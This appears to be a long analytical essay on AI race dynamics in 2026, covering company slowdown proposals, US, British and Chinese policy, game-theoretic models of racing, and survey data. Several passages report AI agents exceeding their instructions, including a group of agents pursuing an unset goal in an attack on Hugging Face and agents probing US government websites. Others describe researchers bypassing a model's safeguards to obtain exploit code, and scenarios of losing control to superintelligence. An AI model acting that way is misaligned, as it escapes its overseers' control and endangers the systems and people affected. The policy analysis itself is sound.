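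Competition can completely hide a leader's tolerance for risk. In the break-even formula, going ahead is worth (1 − p)G − pL. If a rival will build the same system at the same risk whatever the firm does, holding back is worth −pL. The expected loss is the same either way, so going ahead is better whenever (1 − p)G is above zero, which is true of any risk short of certainty. Two leaders whose break-even risks are one in a million and 50% would therefore both go ahead.

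That case is extreme, because another competitor probably makes the race more dangerous. Let r be the risk if the firm stays out and p the risk if it joins. Joining is better when (1 − p)G is greater than (p − r)L. A leader who counts the loss as 20 times the gain, and thinks the risk is 10% without the firm, should join as long as doing so raises the risk to no more than about 14.3%. A leader who believes that joining would lower the risk should always join. So a firm's decision to race may depend less on its tolerance for risk than on its factual beliefs about how joining would change the risk.

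Amodei believes Anthropic's effect is good. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its published safety techniques and compete with it for staff who care about safety. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

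In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, which draws rivals into both races. Mowshowitz also thinks the safety standards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. The idea that rivals will copy a company's safety practices is believable for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk report. It is less believable for practices that would delay a rival by several months.

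### An offer that would tell them apart

Suppose a government proposed a slowdown that bound both firms, took effect only if both accepted it, and punished cheating heavily enough to deter it. The reluctant firm would accept it and the eager firm would refuse.

If enforcement were weak, the reluctant firm might refuse too. If it would keep its own promise and a refusal would leave both firms racing, its choice depends on q, the chance that the rival keeps its promise. If the numbers in the table measure how strongly the firm prefers each outcome, accepting is worth 3q and refusing is worth 1, so it should accept only if q is above one in three. This is one reason inspectors inside AI companies matter, since they would raise each firm's confidence that the other was complying.

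The offer must also require the leading firm to give something up. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would protect the leader's advantage, so even a firm eager to develop AI quickly might accept it if it were ahead.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

No government made such an offer in 2026, so the year was only a partial test of the companies. The public calls began on 4 June, when Anthropic became the first frontier company to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days earlier, and that sceptics could see such announcements as business strategy.

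On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

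The signers wrote that no single company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Employees of a company reluctant to race would say this, but managers eager to race would also find it useful to have on record. The statement also asked for very little immediate action, and a company could support developing the means to slow down without agreeing on when to use them. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but its endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

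Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had set them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

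In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 the models had become informative, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
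2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own and made the others depend on other companies and governments. A reluctant firm would divide the steps the same way, doing by itself what requires little sacrifice and offering the larger sacrifices only if its rivals join in. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

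Agreeing carried little risk at that moment. Four days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not pause, so company heads had little reason to expect a binding law soon. By the end of November, support was probably a little riskier for them. Lotz observed that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

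On 30 November Amodei outlined a proposed federal law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The law would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, so this proposal comes closer than any of the earlier statements to accepting an enforceable offer in advance.

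On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quoted them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They were describing a firm that would refuse to win a sufficiently dangerous race, which neither table allows for. But the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew, so a lot would depend on who decided that confidence was high enough.

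Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to stop developing AI. Amodei calls a halt or a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe that it can't, he writes, the company would stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. People who reject a halt could therefore still accept a limit on the speed of development.

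### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Sacks argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb and startups cannot. An audit that costs a few million dollars is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt one with ten employees. Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

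The plan's scope partly answers this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that its risk assessments apply when a company trains a new frontier model or deploys one internally, which would seem to exempt most small custom models. VandeHei and Allen answer differently, writing that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. If the law exempts small models, it spares startups but doesn't address that danger, and if it covers them, Sacks is right about the cost.

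Amodei's other requests don't fit the charge well. A company seeking protection would usually want a lenient federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and perhaps a shield against lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions.

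The political scientist Dave Karpf questions the timing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He describes Anthropic as the company currently winning the race, and says it was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's September essay promised that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice their commercial advantage, and even a leading firm eager to keep going might accept a slowdown on those terms. But a rule that benefits the company proposing it could still make everybody safer. Even if Amodei proposed it for Anthropic's benefit, that would count against his motives more than against the law.

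Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, said that technology companies often tell the public one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those bills would have bound both OpenAI and its competitors, so opposing them is better evidence of its preferences than an essay is. OpenAI might still prefer a single national rule to a different one in each state. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said he personally would prefer a formal policy on reporting serious AI incidents, which the company did not yet have.

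### What the companies changed

Anthropic took several steps that involved some sacrifice. It moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior leads. As Constantin reported, it now waits 14 days before letting its most advanced new models help develop their successors.

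Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Slowing alone is the worst outcome in both payoff tables, so neither kind of firm should have chosen it. Perhaps six weeks was too short for Anthropic to lose its lead. The company may also have gained from the delay, which was partly meant to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Or its leaders may care more about safety than the firms in either table do. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, partly because large projects get delayed for ordinary reasons and nobody can check whether training would have begun in November.

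The waiting period is more revealing. Anthropic waits 14 days when it acts alone, but wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. A reluctant firm would accept a much longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too. An eager firm that only wanted to look cautious would have no obvious reason to ask for the longer wait, unless it expected Congress to refuse or thought the rule would hurt its rivals more.

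OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. In late September, it stopped training for the second time in three months, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again. Such a pause shows that some events are alarming enough to stop the company for a time, but gives little indication of how much risk it will accept when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

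The companies did little together. On 29 September six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Because the accord was voluntary, eager and reluctant firms could sign it equally easily. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

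People within a company also disagree about how much risk to take, so its actions don't reveal a single set of preferences. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to stop training new ones, and several thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. These employees have some power because the companies depend on a small number of specialists. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) carried a report that any deal the companies make with one another or with the government will also have to satisfy their top scientists. A decision to delay or release a model may therefore reflect whether researchers or investors had more influence over managers.

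An employee's decision to stay at an AI company is not good evidence that they think the work is safe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought the company was trying its best, and did not announce a resignation.

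### Costs that fall on other people

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), by Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, explains how someone could value humanity's survival and still choose to endanger it. Most of the harm from extinction is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. A person who risks extinction for private gain will therefore take more risk than is best for everyone together, just as a factory owner who pays nothing for dirty air will pollute too much.

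In Grace's first example, someone can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI one for $100. This person believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives of its own, and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources pass to such systems. But a single contract adds very little to that loss and saves $9,900, so the person hires the AI despite caring about humanity.

The second example is closer to the position of a company head. Someone must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. They believe there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity, but calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as that career.

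In an invented example, a person deciding whether to deploy a model values humanity's future at ten careers, slightly more than Grace allows, and would lose half a career by calling off the project. A 1% risk to the future is an expected loss of a tenth of a career, so the person deploys the model. Because the possible loss is 20 times the gain, they would break even at a risk of 4.8%. A stranger who valued humanity's future equally but had no career at stake would accept no risk at all if the model offered the public no other benefit. The two could therefore disagree about deploying the model even if they shared every belief about it and cared equally about humanity.

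Competition strengthens the effect. If a person expects others to deploy dangerous systems anyway, declining to do so barely protects humanity, and the person still loses the benefits. Anthropic's 2024 clause relied on similar reasoning, that the company would add little to the danger if a rival had already created it.

Grace's argument shows that people with ordinary values could behave this way, but it doesn't show that this explains what AI companies do. Her reasons for thinking the behaviour is common are informal. For example, she points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it, which suggests that they care much less about strangers than about themselves. The argument also applies to the public, since the client who hires the AI lawyer is an ordinary customer.

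One objection is that company heads would die in a catastrophe too. Grace answers that a chance of extinction, or extinction far in the future, does not cancel the benefits a person enjoys before then. She expected the harm to take at least decades in a large class of scenarios. The point about timing is weaker for leaders who expect severe danger within a few years, because they have much less time to enjoy the benefits.

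*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everybody, has an online companion that takes up the same objection. *Making Sense of the Death Race* concedes that explanations based on incentives may contain "a grain of truth" but gives more weight to optimism and a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. One of the companion's examples is Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who was killed in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded. Externalities can't explain Valier's recklessness, because he bore much of the risk himself. However, a few cases do not show how often engineers misjudge dangers to themselves, and the companion presents much of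 its account of AI leaders' psychology as a guess.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Leaders who are too optimistic need better evidence, while leaders who would bear only a small part of the harm need a reason to consider the rest. The usual remedy for an externality is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep that liability in place, but they think it is not enough. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and no court would exist to award damages after human extinction.

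## What governments do, and what it reveals

A government can slow every AI developer in its territory at once, which no company can do alone. In September 2026 several heads of leading companies asked for something like this, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that worries about AI crossed party lines. President Trump refused the request. Yet three months earlier his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and had asked OpenAI to hold one back. The British and Chinese governments also combined caution with a wish to remain competitive.

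### The American refusal to slow down

Trump answered Amodei's September essay within a day. He told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He allowed that the country could have guardrails. The next day, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, he called the danger a hoax and said robots would not take over the world. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also quotes a post in which Trump said the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

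Trump gave two reasons for refusing to slow down. He said that robots won't take over and that whoever wins AI wins. The first is a factual claim, and strong enough evidence might change his mind about it. The second would be a reason to hurry even if the danger were real. It is unclear from these remarks which reason matters more to him, or whether he would slow down if he gave up the first.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave competition with China as his only reason for not rushing to regulate AI. He told CNN that if Congress rushed, "we will lose the race to China", and that he would like AI companies to take the lead on safety.

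The administration had held this position from the start. Trump revoked Biden's AI oversight order soon after taking office in January 2025, and six months later published a plan to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. That November he urged Congress to pass a single federal standard, warning that overregulation by the states threatened economic growth (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation*, 2025). In January 2026 David Sacks, then his AI adviser, told an audience at Davos that he feared a "fit of pessimism" in the West and that a mass of state laws could lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). On this view, public anxiety about AI is one of the obstacles to winning.

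According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Washington had little interest in regulation because Trump and Biden both believed the United States must keep its lead in AI or face a world dominated by communist China. But Biden still imposed some oversight, so the belief alone doesn't determine how much caution a president will accept.

### An executive order and a forced withdrawal

The administration moved towards caution in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May with technology executives around him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks all spoke with Trump that morning or the evening before. Trump postponed the signing a few hours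 before it was due, and told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead.

He signed a version twelve days later. The draft would have let companies share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and the final order reduced this to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the system should work:

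1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass it. These become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

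The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It also has little to do with the pace of development that people complain about in polls. Even if every company took part, the government's review would delay a release by a month at most, and a company could keep training and using the model internally in the meantime. The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing its successor.

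The government went much further on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. The Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June.

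Officials acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the withdrawal removed almost no danger. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but rivals and officials can easily test its claim.

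A senior official defended the controls differently, saying that Anthropic's response to the government's concerns had destroyed trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The two sides had been fighting since earlier in the year, when the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The withdrawal could therefore have been a precaution, a punishment or both.

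OpenAI's experience is some evidence that punishment isn't the whole explanation. On 26 June, having just seen what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared it for general release on 8 July. OpenAI was on better terms with the White House than Anthropic was, yet officials held its model back too.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concluded that the "voluntary" system had become compulsory in practice. The Center leans towards the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours faster technological progress, reached the same conclusion in June. The administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions*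 (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the approach a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

These events show that the administration will delay a leading American model, even during a race with China, when it sees a specific way hostile people could misuse it. This caution is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials will accept any risk for speed. But officials feared foreign hackers using an American product. Until the autumn, they said far less about AI escaping human control, the danger that worried Amodei. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

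### Bills that do not reach a vote

Congress produced many proposals in 2026 but passed none that would slow frontier AI. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One would have required developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

The Senate was no quicker. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect any of three proposals to advance: the bill from Kennedy, a Republican, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed the leaders of Congress to hold a vote on their joint bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on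 Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). So the proposals had sponsors in both parties, but party leaders control the timetable and had not scheduled them. Johnson, the most important of those leaders in the House, had just said that hasty regulation would lose the race.

Three stronger bills were under discussion by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

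| Bill | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive of the three |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer | The government could limit how fast AI capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pace. It has a Republican co-sponsor, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Amodei's September warning concerned the next 6 to 12 months. Trump could veto any of the three bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. A year earlier, Trump had wanted Congress to cancel stronger state laws, but none of these bills would do that. The range of proposals that politicians take seriously has therefore moved towards caution.

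### Britain waits for other countries

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His reason, given in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

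Burnham has come as close to the public's view as any head of government quoted here, but he has not put it into British law. His party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September 2026. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham thinks international principles should come first.

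A reasonable argument for that order is that companies train most frontier models outside Britain, so a strict British law might drive away investment and hardly change the pace of development elsewhere. British voters seem to want action at both levels. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a September 2023 poll in which 60% of people in the United Kingdom said their own government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 64% said the same of governments internationally.

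Still, a speech commits Britain to very little. A government could announce a compact and postpone the bill whether it wanted a slowdown or only wanted credit for supporting one. Burnham could make his position clearer by publishing a bill that would take effect once a certain number of other countries had passed similar ones. It would cost British companies nothing in the meantime, and other governments would know exactly what Britain was offering.

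### China regulates, and keeps building

Sheehan (2026) reports in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that over four years China has introduced the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world. They include compulsory registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots, and early safeguards for AI agents. These regulations suggest that China has some interest in restraint, which Americans who argue against a slowdown often assume it lacks.

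Much of this has little to do with catastrophe. The early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the state's control of information, and Sheehan judges that the system as a whole did not dramatically slow innovation. China has shown that it will make its companies submit to a regulator, but not that it would give up progress at the frontier to avoid a disaster. Its rules still weaken Johnson's argument, since a country can evidently test and register its models without dropping out of the race.

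The US and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. After another summit in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this promise.

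Neither leader has committed to going slower. In July, Sheehan wrote that binding agreements with real penalties were probably out of reach for now, and nothing either side published in the autumn contradicts him.

### Why a majority may not get its way

Elections give more weight than polls do to opinions that decide votes. As of 2025, few respondents had named technology when Gallup regularly asked about the country's most important problem. The issue has become more prominent since then, and Garekar wrote in September that lawmakers were under increasing pressure before the November elections. Even so, few voters seem to choose candidates mainly for their positions on AI.

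Suppose that a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 64,000 think AI is moving too fast and 8,000 think it is moving too slowly. Only 2% of the first group and 5% of the second would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who supports a slowdown then gains 1,280 votes and loses 400. A hostile campaign group might respond with advertisements, on AI or any other subject, that take another 1,000 votes from the candidate. The position would then lose the candidate 120 votes overall, although its supporters outnumber its opponents by eight to one.

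The AI industry funds both sides of the argument over regulation, but in very unequal amounts. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced at the start of 2026 that it had raised $125 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. These are early figures for the November election, and they don't measure how many votes the money changed.

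Distrust further weakens the majority's influence. Voters who trust neither party on AI may not punish a politician who ignores them, because they don't believe the other candidate would do better. People who doubt that the government can regulate AI well may also hesitate to fight for a new regulator.

Access to the president may matter more than elections. In May three rich and well-connected men spoke to Trump, and the signing of an AI executive order did not take place. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI* says he "backed down" when billionaires got him on the phone. Kelly, a Democrat, has a reason to put it that way, but Kahn's (2026) *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* gives a similar account and notes that much of Trump's own political movement favours regulating AI.

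The executives' calls probably mattered less than this suggests. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case he needed little persuading. He also signed a similar order less than two weeks later, with a shorter review. If the calls had any lasting effect, it was probably to shorten the review from 60 days.

### What officials may know

Officials may have good reasons to disregard the polls. They see intelligence about China's programmes, classified tests of what new models can do, and reports of attacks that never become public. If this evidence suggests that a rival is close behind, a government could reasonably press ahead while most citizens, who haven't seen it, would prefer to wait. The gap would then be a disagreement about facts, and citizens might agree with the government if they saw the same evidence.

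This is plausible for one part of the problem, since governments are probably better informed than anyone about what a rival state will do if they hold back. They have no such advantage in judging how dangerous the technology is. Sacks told the company heads in September, "I don't see what you see in the lab". He offered this as a reason for them to slow down voluntarily if their models frightened them. But it also means one of the people who did most to shape American policy was less informed about the danger than the executives asking him for rules.

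The events of June also weaken the argument. They are the clearest case of private information changing American policy, and that information made the government more cautious. If secret evidence generally favoured speed, we would expect officials who saw more of it to worry less.

Nobody outside the government can test the claim while the evidence stays secret. Many people also doubt official expertise. In a 2023 survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 63% of Americans said regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. But citizens don't need secret evidence to assess Trump's public case, which is that America is ahead, that he wants it to stay ahead and that the robots aren't coming.

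### The trust dilemma

If the United States keeps racing because it fears China, it matters a great deal how each country would act if it could be sure what the other would do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) study a race between states to build superintelligence. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and argue that those assumptions make racing a mistake.

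The three assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent; that states are rational and well informed about this; and that they care most about their own survival, so they race to avoid being at a rival's mercy and "not out of a pursuit of expansion or hegemony".

Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises. A rival that sees it is about to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres first, which could start a war between nuclear powers. Second, people are most likely to lose control of the system during a very sudden leap in capability, but only such a leap would give a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. Third, even a superintelligence under perfect control would give the few people who commanded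 it enormous power over their own country, perhaps enough to end its democracy.

With dangers this large, a state that cares about survival would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first. Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. Their illustrative numbers give each state these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
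| State races | 2 | 1 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 10 if it also holds back and 2 if it races. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Neither state gains by changing course alone, so mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

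If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above one in nine, about 11%. States in this position would need only enough evidence to believe there is a modest chance that the other side will hold back. They wouldn't need perfect inspections or much goodwill.

Mistrust can still lead a government to accept the risk of building a superintelligence. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers the result equally bad whether China keeps control or not. A government that cares only about national survival will then accept the 10% risk.

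That conclusion depends on treating Chinese domination as no better than human extinction. Suppose a citizen considers extinction five times as bad as domination, and expects China to keep control of whatever it builds. The expected loss is then 0.5 (0.1 × 5) from building and 0.2 (0.2 × 1) from holding back, so the citizen would hold back, using the same estimates that led the government to build. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, similarly said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first test igniting the atmosphere.

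### A leader who would rather win

The model assumes that states seek survival rather than supremacy. It fails if a leader prefers winning to mutual restraint, even if that leader is rational and perfectly informed.

The change can be gradual. Let w be the value of racing while the rival holds back, which is 2 in the table above. With the other numbers unchanged, holding back is better only if q is greater than 1/(11 − w).

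| Value of winning alone (w) | Trust needed before holding back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| 12 | No amount is enough |

A leader who sets w at 9 still prefers mutual restraint, but needs far better evidence that the rival will stop than a leader who sets it at 2. Above 10, the leader will race even if the rival is certain to stop. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the leader is like the reluctant firm described earlier. A leader who prefers a race to mutual restraint, because a race offers a chance of victory, is like the eager firm and would refuse any treaty.

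One reason a leader could have a high w is a belief that the danger of losing control is small, as Trump's remark about robots suggests, and good evidence might correct that belief. Another is that the leader values national supremacy for itself. On a podcast in 2025, Sacks said winning means that "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", which goes well beyond survival.

The third way comes from a leader's personal stake. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger to the state. It would be a danger to citizens, but the leader might hold that power and gain from it. A president and the public could then agree on every probability in the table and still want different things from the race. The model can't represent this difference because it treats each state as a single actor.

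Johnson's stated position fits the trust dilemma. His only objection to a moratorium was that China would overtake the United States, so he would have no reason left to object if inspectors could show that China had stopped. Trump's position is harder to place, because "whoever wins AI, wins" could express a fear of losing or a desire to win.

Such inspections would be difficult to arrange. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare, which finds that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to help an enemy. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about monitoring superintelligence because they expect projects to build it to look different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence were also selling chatbots and coding tools from the same data centres, so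 an inspector would have to look inside some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

Sheehan's more modest proposal does not require leaders to prefer restraint. He wants each country to make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and to share some methods of testing for dangerous abilities. He would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. A president set on winning the race has reason to agree, because losing control of the system would also mean losing the race. That president would not have the same reason to accept a delay that let China catch up.

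## Surveys that compare the public with AI experts and company staff

Decision-makers may see less danger in AI than the public does, or they may see the same danger and accept it. Pollsters rarely reach company heads or ministers, so most of the evidence comes from AI researchers and company staff, who know the technology well but mostly don't decide how fast it develops.

### Pew's paired surveys

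Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024 for its 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, emailed those it could trace in the United States, and asked them to confirm that their work related to AI. Some of the conferences were about policy or ethics, so not all of these experts build AI systems.

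| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
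| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

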